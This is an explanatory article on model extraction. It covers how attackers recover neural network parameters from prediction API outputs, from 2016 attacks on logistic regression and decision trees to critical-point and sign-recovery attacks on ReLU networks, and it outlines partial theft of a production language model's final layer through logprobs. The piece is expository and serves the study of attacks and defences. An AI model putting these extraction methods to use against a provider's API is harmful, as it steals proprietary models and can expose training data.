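# Recovering neural network parameters through prediction API queries

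## What it means to recover a model's parameters from its answers

Parameter recovery means computing a hidden model's parameters from chosen inputs and the outputs they produce. Parameters are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. The target is usually a neural network that a company keeps on its own machines and charges customers to use by the query. The attacker is a customer who can send inputs and read the outputs but cannot open the files that hold the network. Most papers call this "model extraction" or "model stealing", terms that also cover looser kinds of copying.

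*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to work by Baum in 1991. Cryptographers took it up much later, after *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compared it with breaking a cipher. An encryption algorithm is a function containing a secret key, which a codebreaker may try to work out by choosing messages and seeing their encryptions. Similarly, an attacker chooses a network's inputs and tries to work out its secret weights from the outputs. Cipher designers spent decades learning to build functions that resist such attacks. Neural networks are trained to be accurate, so it would be surprising if they also resisted them.

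### From a prompt to a logprob

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and then usually applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases together are the parameters, written θ, and the whole network is a function f_θ. A prediction API is a service that accepts an input x and returns f_θ(x), or some part of it, while keeping θ hidden. Theoretical papers call this service an oracle.

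A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write this as softmax(W·g(p)), where p is the prompt and g is everything in the model except its last step. The output of g is the hidden vector, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The matrix W, the final projection layer, has one row per token in the vocabulary and turns the hidden vector into one raw score, or logit, per token. In the LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

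Suppose a toy model has three tokens and h = 2, and some prompt gives the hidden vector (2, 1). The rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "fish". The dot product of the hidden vector with each row gives logits of 2, 1 and −1. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their total, 10.475. The probabilities are 0.705 for "cat", 0.259 for "dog" and 0.035 for "fish".

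A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. The three logprobs here are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349. Each equals the token's logit minus 2.349, the logarithm of the total. The logprobs therefore preserve the differences between the logits but not their overall level, so logits of 102, 101 and 99 would have given the same three probabilities. A complete list of logprobs is nearly as useful to an attacker as the logits themselves.

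### How good a copy has to be

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out the goals an attacker might have, and later papers mostly use its terms. The loosest goal is task accuracy, where the attacker maximises the probability that the copy's answer equals the true label on the task's natural data. This definition does not refer to the original model, and a copy may be more accurate than the original.

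Fidelity is the copy's agreement with the original model, whether the original is right or wrong, on inputs from a chosen distribution. In their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues counted two models as agreeing on an input when both ranked the same label first. Functional equivalence is stricter because it requires the copy to give the same output as the original on every possible input, including noise that no user would send.

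*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference between fidelity and accuracy with a classifier that separates crosses from dots by a straight line and gets four points wrong. A second line at a slightly different angle that gets the same four points wrong has perfect fidelity on that data. A third line that classifies every point correctly is more accurate but has lower fidelity. Someone who wants to stop paying for the service would take the third line, but someone studying the original's weaknesses, say to craft inputs that fool it, needs the second line or, better still, the original.

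Training a new model on the original's answers works well when the copy only has to be accurate. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues reached 95.8% accuracy with only 250 queries and a pool of unlabelled images; the original scored 97.4%. Matching the original's answers, or fidelity, was harder. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they gave the copies the same starting weights as the original and the same order of training examples, so that only the graphics processors' rounding behaviour varied. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. An attacker who wants functional equivalence has to calculate the weights by a method other than training.

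Computers round numbers, so in practice equality on every input needs a tolerance. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. Usage varies slightly, and in the 2024 work on production language models, "fidelity" means approximate functional equivalence.

Even this goal is impractical for some networks. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks of width 3k that output zero on all but at most one in p^k inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. An attacker needs on the order of p^k queries to find an input with a nonzero output. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries for a network only 30 neurons wide. People don't deliberately train such networks, but the construction shows that no efficient attack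 works on every network, so every practical attack relies on assumptions about its target.

### Why exact recovery means exact up to symmetries

The strictest goal imaginable is the stored numbers themselves, each in its place. Jagielski and colleagues call this a strawman, since no attacker can reach it through queries. A small network shows why. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

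At the input (3, 1) both neurons have the value 3, and the output is 9 − 3 + 5 = 11. Swapping the two neurons changes the stored file but not their sum, so every output stays the same. Another option is to multiply the left-hand neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, which turns its term into 0.3·ReLU(20x₁ + 10x₂ − 40). At (3, 1) this term is 0.3 × 30 = 9, as before, and it matches the original at every other input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The factor must be positive because a negative one would make the neuron active on the wrong side of its boundary.

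A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves every output the same. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d neurons has d free scale factors and d! possible orderings, so ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering neurons preserves the outputs for any activation function that the whole layer shares. Free scaling does not preserve them for smooth functions such as tanh, but flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together still does, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025).

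Language models have their own symmetries. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the toy model above, adding (1, 1) to each row raises all three logits by 3. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain attention layers that compare tokens using two matrices, the query and key matrices. Zhao and colleagues point out that, because only a product of the two affects the output, one can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final projection layers of two OpenAI models, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix.

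Apart from these symmetries, a ReLU network's answers can determine its parameters in many cases, which favors attackers. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of parameter settings that the function determines completely, up to reordering and scaling. The number of independent directions in which the function can vary is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The example above has nine parameters and two hidden neurons, so its function can vary in seven independent directions.

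The region does not cover the whole parameter space, however. A neuron that never switches on has no effect on the output, so no query can reveal its weights. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where further symmetries remain even though every neuron is needed. Mathematicians have fully classified the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, but *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the general case for deeper networks as still unknown.

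A network with its neurons shuffled and rescaled gives the same answers as the original, so an attacker loses little by recovering that version instead. "Exact recovery" in this field therefore always means exact up to these symmetries. The symmetries do make an attack harder to score, because researchers must line up the recovered neurons with the true ones before they can measure the error in the weights.

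### What the attacker can see and send

Jagielski and colleagues distinguished five levels of output, from the winning label alone up to the full logits. Language models add two more cases, since an API may return the ranking of the tokens without their probabilities, or only generated text. The levels look like this for the toy model.

| The API returns | Answer in the toy example | What the attacker loses |
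|---|---|---|
| All logits | 2, 1, −1 | Nothing |
| All logprobs | −0.349, −1.349, −3.349 | The common level of the logits |
| Top-k logprobs, with k = 1 | cat: −0.349 | How "dog" and "fish" share the remaining 0.295 |
| Full ranking | cat, dog, fish | The size of every gap |
| Label only | cat | Everything below first place |
| Text only | One token drawn at random, "cat" about 71 times in 100 | The probabilities behind the draw |

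The rows are not strictly ordered by how much they reveal, because a full ranking covers every token in the vocabulary but gives no magnitudes, while top-k logprobs give precise magnitudes for a handful of tokens. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) use the fact that softmax preserves order, so a ranking by probability is also a ranking by logit. They add that APIs have increasingly stopped offering token probabilities.

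According to *Create a model response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, a request can include text, images or files, and the reply is text, optionally with logprobs. Whether logprobs are available depends on the model. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Luna supports that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

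The inputs an attacker can submit matter as much as the outputs the attacker receives. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input. The attacker can then measure a slope by changing one coordinate very slightly and observing how the output changes. This does not work with text prompts, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by a tiny amount.

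Numerical precision also limits what an attacker can recover. The same 2020 attack was designed for 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about sixteen decimal digits. Production language models may calculate with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. A 16-bit number carries about three digits, so rounding can hide the small differences an attacker wants to measure.

Most papers also assume that an attacker can observe only the model's answers. An attacker with physical access to the hardware can observe more. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2019 attack in which Batina and others recovered a network's weights by monitoring the power consumption of the microprocessor that ran it. A provider cannot defend against this kind of attack by changing what its API returns.

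### Distillation and stolen files

Distillation means training a new model to imitate another model's outputs. The new model may differ in architecture and size, and its weights need not correspond to the original's. The new model can still do commercial damage. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) warns that people can use distillation to replicate a proprietary model without direct access to its architecture or training data.

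Stealing a weight file requires a physical or digital break-in but no mathematics. The thief gets every stored number, including the order and scale of the neurons, which no sequence of queries could reveal. Finlayson and colleagues describe how to test an alleged leak of this kind by collecting a few token rankings from the official API and checking whether the final projection layer in the leaked file could have produced them.

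## Solving for the weights of simple models: the attacks of 2016

Theorists worked on this problem long before commercial prediction APIs existed. In 1991 Baum considered networks with one hidden layer of threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit divides the input space along a flat boundary. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang explain how to find one. The learner starts with two inputs that produce different outputs, so at least one boundary crosses the line between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half to search next, and each halving adds one bit of precision. In n dimensions, n points on the same boundary give n equations, enough to solve for that unit's weights.

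Baum proved that an algorithm using queries can learn networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. Learning from a fixed set of examples is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so nobody knows an efficient method for the worst case. In larger networks, a line can cross several boundaries, and a search along it may keep finding some and missing others. Baum and Lang still found at least 197 boundaries in each of five trials on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units.

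In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered spammers, who can send messages to a test account to see which ones the filter blocks. Many spam filters are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that when the features are continuous, an attacker who sees only the labels can find every weight to any desired precision, up to a common scale, with a polynomial number of queries. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, even deciding whether a given feature can change the label is NP-complete.

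### Logistic regression in d + 1 queries

By 2016 several companies were selling machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded data, the provider trained a model on it, and the model answered queries over the internet. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, noticed that the APIs of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned confidence values along with labels, usually the probability the model gave to each class. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other customers for predictions, and Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. A customer who could work out the model would no longer have to pay for its predictions.

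All of the services offered logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification. The model has one weight for each of its d input features, plus a bias b, and it returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The probability of the other class is 1 − p. Dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^(w·x + b), and taking the logarithm gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which the attacker can calculate from the answer. The attacker also chose x, so each query gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. The attacker can find all of them with d + 1 queries, provided the inputs give independent equations.

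Suppose a model has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. An attacker who knows only that the model has two inputs sends it three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias from the other two values gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. There are no hidden neurons to reorder or rescale, so these are the model's actual weights. The attacker can pick all the inputs in advance and send them as a single batch.

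Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on a range of public and synthetic datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's price. Every copy gave the same label as its original on all the inputs they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data.

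### Fitting the equations that are not linear

A model with c classes has c weight vectors and c biases, or c(d + 1) parameters in total. A softmax model divides by a total over all the classes, so every equation contains every unknown. Tramèr and colleagues treated this as a fitting problem. The attacker guesses some parameters, computes the probabilities they would produce on the queried inputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch. People train such models the same way, but with labels as targets instead of probabilities, so standard training software needs little modification. With a small penalty on large weights, the mismatch has a single minimum, so the optimiser cannot get stuck elsewhere.

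In softmax models, differences between the classes' logprobs are linear in x, so d + 1 sufficiently precise answers would again determine the model, up to a common shift in the scores. But fitting also applies to models that can't be solved this way, including neural networks.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. They trained it on the Adult census dataset to choose among five racial categories, and trained a softmax model on the same task for comparison. The table gives their agreement on labels for held-out data and for inputs drawn uniformly at random.

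| Target | Parameters | Queries | Agreement, held-out data | Agreement, random inputs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% | 2.6 s |
| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% | 3.1 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% | 155 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% | 168 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% | 195 s |
| Network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 89 s |

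All of this ran on an ordinary laptop. The softmax copy's probabilities also matched the original's to within 10⁻⁷, which is strong evidence that the two are functionally equivalent. The evidence for the network is weaker, because the results measure label agreement and the optimiser can settle in a local minimum, a set of weights that differs from the original but that no small change improves. The network copy is very faithful by the standards of later work, but the results do not establish that the attack recovered the original weights.

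It also helps the attacker to know the target model's type. Tramèr and colleagues copied the 530-parameter softmax model into a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 111,005 parameters. Even with ten times as many queries, the copy agreed with the original on only 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01.

Recovering a model's parameters can expose the people in its training data as well as the model itself. Kernel logistic regression, an uncommon variant of logistic regression, stores some of its training examples as parameters. When Tramèr and colleagues solved for the parameters of one such model, which stored 20 images of handwritten digits, they obtained recognisable versions of those images. They also extracted a face-recognition model trained on 40 people, then used the copy to reconstruct those people's faces. This took 41,216 queries, while reconstructing all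 40 faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000.

### Decision trees

Equation-solving does not work on decision trees, which BigML's customers used heavily. A tree applies a sequence of tests to an input, such as whether its size is at most 40, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a label and a confidence value. Small changes to the input usually leave it in the same leaf, so the confidence does not vary smoothly and there is no equation to solve. Different leaves often have different confidence values, so Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence together to identify the leaf an input had reached.

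Their example is a tree that tests an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker queries a red object of size 50 and notes the tag. Changing the size to 0 and then to 100 gives two other tags, so the tree has size thresholds on either side of 50. Repeated halving locates them at 40 and 60. The attacker then goes back to size 50 and tries each colour in turn, which shows that the original leaf holds red objects with sizes above 40 and up to 60. Each new tag marks another leaf, and the attacker explores these leaves the same way until none are left.

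A faster version of the attack worked on BigML because its API accepted queries with missing features. When a query reached a test on a missing feature, the API returned the value stored at that node. An empty query therefore stopped at the root. The attacker could fill in one feature at a time, see which one moved the query further down, and reconstruct the tree from the top. For a tree with 318 leaves trained on US tax records, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

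The attack on a decision tree can miss one of the tree's tests when two leaves return the same label and confidence, because the attacker sees no change when a changed feature moves the input from one leaf to the other. One tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. The copy produced by the basic search agreed with the tree on 92.45% of held-out data. The top-down search still recovered a copy that agreed on every input tested, since the outputs at intermediate nodes helped to separate the branches.

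### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then ran the attacks over the internet against real services. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and told the affected companies in February 2016. In each case below, the copy matched the original on 100% of the inputs they tested.

| Service | Model and dataset | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, Circles | 278 | 28 s |
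| Amazon | Logistic regression, Digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, Iris | 644 | 68 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, Adult | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree, German Credit | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree, Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

Waiting for replies took up most of the attacks' running time. Each reply took about a tenth of a second from Amazon and half a second from BigML. The most expensive Amazon attack cost 15 cents.

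Amazon's service was harder to attack than the toy example because it transformed the inputs before applying the weights. By default it sorted numbers into bins, whose edges the attacker did not know, and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by searching for the values at which the output changed. Because Amazon set everything corresponding to an omitted feature to zero, they could isolate a single unknown weight by sending a query with just one feature filled in. The documentation did not explain all of this, so they guessed the missing details, ran the attack, and checked whether the copy agreed with the original.

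*Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), a post on BigML's blog, replied that no BigML customer was charging for predictions, and that the only black-box models on the platform were the ones the researchers had made. It also argued that the exact attack works only on single trees, and that BigML could easily detect and throttle the systematic searching needed to copy a complex classifier. The point about customers is fair and limits the damage the attack could have done at BigML in 2016. Throttling might well stop a search that takes thousands of queries, but it would protect a logistic regression much less, because the attacker needs only a few dozen inputs, which can be random.

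### Rounding the answers and hiding them

A provider could return less precise probabilities. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, while Amazon returned sixteen significant digits. In the toy model, rounding to two places gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, from which the same calculation recovers w = (1.95, −0.98) and b = 0.49. These are close to the exact values, and the attacker can send extra queries to average out some of the error.

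Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding was more effective for some classification trees, because it gave more leaves the same tag. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on most of these trees, but on two of them the attack held up until the rounding reached two places.

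Returning only the label is a stronger restriction. It also creates a new symmetry, since doubling every weight and the bias leaves all the labels unchanged. The attacker can still find the ratios with the method of Lowd and Meek. Suppose the toy model returns "yes" whenever 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is positive. The attacker sets x₂ = 0 and finds, by repeatedly halving the search interval, that the label changes at x₁ = −0.25. The attacker then moves one unit further into the "no" region, to x₁ = −1.25, and lowers x₂ until the label changes again, at x₂ = −2. One unit of x₁ offsets two units of x₂, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.5.

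This took about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, some 50 times as many as solving equations from probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues also tried an approach that needs fewer queries but produces only a close copy. The attacker trains a copy on some labelled inputs, queries the points where the copy's predictions are least certain, and retrains. With 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs. For models with more than two classes, the same approach passed 99.9% agreement with 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as equation-solving. Those queries would cost only $13 at Google's minimum price. Hiding the probabilities made the attacks slower but not expensive, and also took away information that honest customers might want.

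Neural networks were harder to copy from labels alone. Choosing queries carefully worked little better than choosing them at random. With 108,200 queries per network, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of held-out data and 98.24% of random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would save an attacker money compared with paying for predictions. Only later methods recovered deep networks exactly from labels.

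### Why the method stops at shallow models

The attack recovered the face-recognition model's probabilities to within about 0.001, even though that model had 412,160 parameters, almost 200 times as many as the small network. Size is therefore not the main obstacle. The face-recognition model had no hidden layer, so each score was a weighted sum of the inputs and the fitting problem had no false minima to trap the optimiser.

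In a network with a hidden layer, the unknown output weights multiply the results of a nonlinear function that contains other unknown weights. Taking logarithms removes the softmax but not this nonlinear function, so the attacker has to use ordinary neural network training, whose result depends on the starting point. Sending more queries helped with 20 hidden neurons, but it does not guarantee finding the original weights, and each further layer adds another unknown transformation between the inputs and the outputs. Baum's method located the hidden units one at a time, from the places where the output jumped, instead of fitting all the weights at once.

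## Recovering ReLU networks from the points where neurons switch on

Baum studied threshold networks, whose output jumps. A ReLU network's output bends instead, and an attacker can search for the bends in much the same way.

A ReLU neuron switches on when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias rises above zero. It is linear on either side of that switch, so a network of such neurons is piecewise linear. The possible inputs fall into regions in which no neuron switches, and inside each region the output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. The rate changes only where a neuron switches on or off. An input that makes a neuron's sum exactly zero is a critical point of that neuron. Networks with smooth activation functions have no critical points, so attacks that rely on them do not work on those networks.

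The smallest example has one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1)

The function 3·max(0, 2x − 1) is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who queries it can find the kink at 0.5 and the jump of 6 in the slope. But the attacker cannot determine that the 6 is the product of a weight of 2 inside the neuron and a weight of 3 outside it, because of the scaling symmetry: 6·max(0, x − 0.5) gives the same outputs.

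A different ambiguity causes more trouble. Consider

6·max(0, 0.5 − x) + 6x − 3

Below 0.5 the neuron contributes 3 − 6x, which cancels the other terms and leaves zero. Above 0.5 the neuron is off and 6x − 3 remains. This function is identical to the original, but their neurons are active on opposite sides of the kink. In a larger network, other active neurons could supply the extra 6x − 3, so the kink alone does not show which side is active. Attackers therefore first recover a neuron's signature, which is its weights up to a scale factor, and then its sign, which determines the side of the boundary where it is active.

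### One hidden layer, step by step

The network with two inputs and two hidden neurons used earlier is large enough to show the whole procedure:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

The attacker knows the architecture but none of the parameters. They choose a line through the input space, say x₂ = 0, and measure the slope at points along it by finite differences, querying two inputs a tiny distance apart and dividing the change in output by that distance. At x₁ = 1 the output is 3 and the slope is −1. At x₁ = 3 the output is 7 and the slope is 5. The slopes differ, so at least one neuron switches between these points.

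Because the output is linear on either side of the kink, the attacker can locate it faster than with the repeated halving used in Baum's method. The attacker calculates that the two pieces, 4 − x₁ and 5x₁ − 8, would meet at x₁ = 2 with an output of 2. A query at (2, 0) returns 2, which suggests a single kink at that point. A different output would mean that several neurons switch in the interval, and the attacker would halve it and try again. The same search finds the line's other kink at x₁ = −1.

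This check can pass at a point where no neuron switches. For example, if the attacker starts from x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 3, the extended lines meet at x₁ = 2.6, where the predicted and true outputs are both 5. Carlini and colleagues used this shortcut in their 2020 attack and found such false matches rare in practice.

The attacker now measures how sharply the output bends at each critical point, using three queries per direction. They add the outputs a small step ahead and a small step behind, subtract twice the output at the point itself, and divide by the step. At (2, 0), with a step of 0.01 along x₁, the result is (2.05 + 2.01 − 4) / 0.01 = 6. The neuron that is not switching has the same slope on both sides, so its contribution cancels out.

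| Critical point | Bend along x₁ | Bend along x₂ | Bend along both at once | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 9 | (1, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | (1, −1) |

Each bend is proportional to the size of one of the neuron's weights, so the ratio of the bends gives the ratio of their sizes. Moving along both inputs at once shows whether the weights have the same sign. The two bends add up at (2, 0), so the weights there have the same sign, but they cancel at (−1, 0), so the weights there have opposite signs. The neuron's sum must be zero at its critical point, which determines the bias. At (2, 0) this gives a bias of −2, and the boundary x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2 = 0 is the same line as the original 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 = 0.

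To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves the input in a direction that changes this neuron's sum but not the other neuron's. The direction (1, 1) works from (2, 0) because adding the same amount to both inputs does not change x₁ − x₂ + 1. A step forward to (3, 1) raises the output from 2 to 11, while a step back to (1, −1) leaves it at 2, so the neuron is active on the forward side.

After doing the same for the other neuron, the attacker can calculate what the hidden layer outputs for any input. Only the two outgoing weights and the final bias are still unknown, and three more queries give three linear equations for them. The result is

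6·ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

which equals the original at every input.

Two earlier groups worked out most of this. In 2019 Milli and colleagues showed how to reconstruct a network with one hidden layer if the attacker can obtain its gradients (its slopes in every input direction). According to Carlini and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues then replaced the gradients with finite differences, so that ordinary queries were enough, and dealt with the resulting rounding errors. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues write instead, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), that the attack by Jagielski and colleagues still relied on leaked gradients. The account by Carlini and colleagues is probably right, because Carlini and Jagielski worked on both that paper and the one describing the attack.

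### Peeling off one layer at a time

For a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first hidden layer, uses it to calculate the inputs to the second, and attacks the second as if it were the first. Around the same time as Jagielski and colleagues' paper, Rolnick and Körding showed that this could work in theory for networks of any depth, but their program recovered only the first two layers and needed tens to hundreds of millions of queries. Carlini and colleagues recovered parameters more precisely with far fewer queries, and had to solve several problems that don't arise with a single layer.

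A search along a line finds critical points from every layer but does not show which layer each one comes from. A first-layer neuron's sum is a linear function of the input, so its boundary is flat across the whole input space. A later neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. The attacker therefore runs the first-layer calculation at every critical point and keeps the signatures that repeat, because points from the same first-layer neuron all give the same signature, while results from later layers rarely match. If the search hits all N neurons about equally often, somewhat more than N log N critical points should include at least two for each neuron.

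The attacker can't change the second layer's inputs one at a time, because they are the outputs of the first layer. Instead, they change the network's input in random directions, calculate how the second layer's inputs move, measure the bend in each direction, and solve linear equations for the weights. On average, about half of the first-layer neurons are inactive at any given point. These neurons output zero, so the equations contain no information about the second-layer weights attached to them.

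Several critical points of the same neuron can fill these gaps. Suppose one point gives the weights as (2, 4, ?, 1) and another gives (?, 8, 6, 2), each up to a scale factor. Where both entries are known, the second vector's are twice the first's, so halving the second vector and combining it with the first gives (2, 4, 3, 1). The matching factor is also evidence that both points belong to the same neuron.

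A neuron that never switches within the range of inputs searched has no critical point to find. This matters little if the neuron is always off. If it is always on, it acts as a linear function, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that the recovered weights of the next layer absorb this function.

The main obstacle was recovering the neurons' signs. The method from the small example works only if the attacker can change one neuron's value while holding the others in its layer fixed. This requires layers that narrow quickly enough from input to output, which most networks of practical interest don't have. For those networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. They collected critical points of a single neuron in the following layer by tracing its boundary from one region into the next. A single linear equation fits all of these points under the right combination,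 but almost certainly not under a wrong one. The number of queries grows only linearly with the width of the layer, but the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

The table gives some of their results. A network's name lists the size of each layer from input to output. The earlier attack is Jagielski and colleagues' for the network with one hidden layer, and Rolnick and Körding's for the others.

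| Network | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case error | Earlier attack on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 | Error of 2^5.1 with 2^20.2 queries |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 | Error of 2^−3.4 with 2^22 queries |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 2^17.1 | 2^−38.7 | No recovery in ten attempts |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 | Not reported |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 | Not reported |

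The largest network was a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Extracting it took less than an hour and about three million queries, or about 30 per parameter. At Google's minimum 2016 price, the queries would have cost about $1,500. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^−25, or 0.00000003.

The attack was less general than the figure of 100,000 parameters suggests. All but 128 of those parameters were in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The largest network with more than one hidden layer had only 4,020 parameters. The attack also relied on raw scores at full 64-bit precision, which commercial APIs seldom return.

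Finding the exact worst-case error is NP-hard, so Carlini and colleagues computed upper bounds on it. They matched the recovered neurons to the true ones, measured the remaining errors in the weights, and calculated how much those errors could grow from layer to layer. For some networks the matching failed even though the copy was accurate to 2^−45 on all but one in a billion inputs. They suspected further symmetries, of the kind Grillo and Montúfar later found.

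### Recovering signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a technique they call the neuron wiggle. Starting at a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker looks for a small change to the layer's inputs that moves this neuron's sum as much as possible. The best change is parallel to the neuron's weights, or as close to parallel as the earlier layers allow. The attacker can calculate it from the signature alone, because a wrong sign only reverses the direction.

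In a layer of d neurons, a wiggle chosen to move the target neuron typically moves each of the others by only about 1/√d as much, or a sixteenth as much when d is 256. The attacker queries the network on either side of the critical point, once with the wiggle added and once with it subtracted, and compares each output with the output at the critical point. The side with the larger change is probably the active one, because the ReLU blocks the target neuron's change on the inactive side.

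The other neurons can make this comparison give the wrong answer. Suppose they change the output by −2 on the active side and by 2 on the inactive side. If the target neuron adds 5 on its active side, the total changes are 3 and 2, and the attacker picks the correct side. If it adds only 3, the totals are 1 and 2, and the attacker picks the wrong one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues repeated the test at 200 critical points per neuron and took a majority vote. The vote helps because each neuron's effect on the output varies from point to point, depending on which later neurons are active.

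The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so this effect is constant, and the vote can give the wrong sign for a neuron with a small outgoing weight however often the attacker repeats it. For that layer, they solve a system of linear equations that gives all the signs at once. These techniques also work when the output passes through a softmax, since the kinks can still be detected.

They tested the methods on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. It classified 52% of the test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected network but far below the best image classifiers. Recovering all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

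### From signs to a complete extraction

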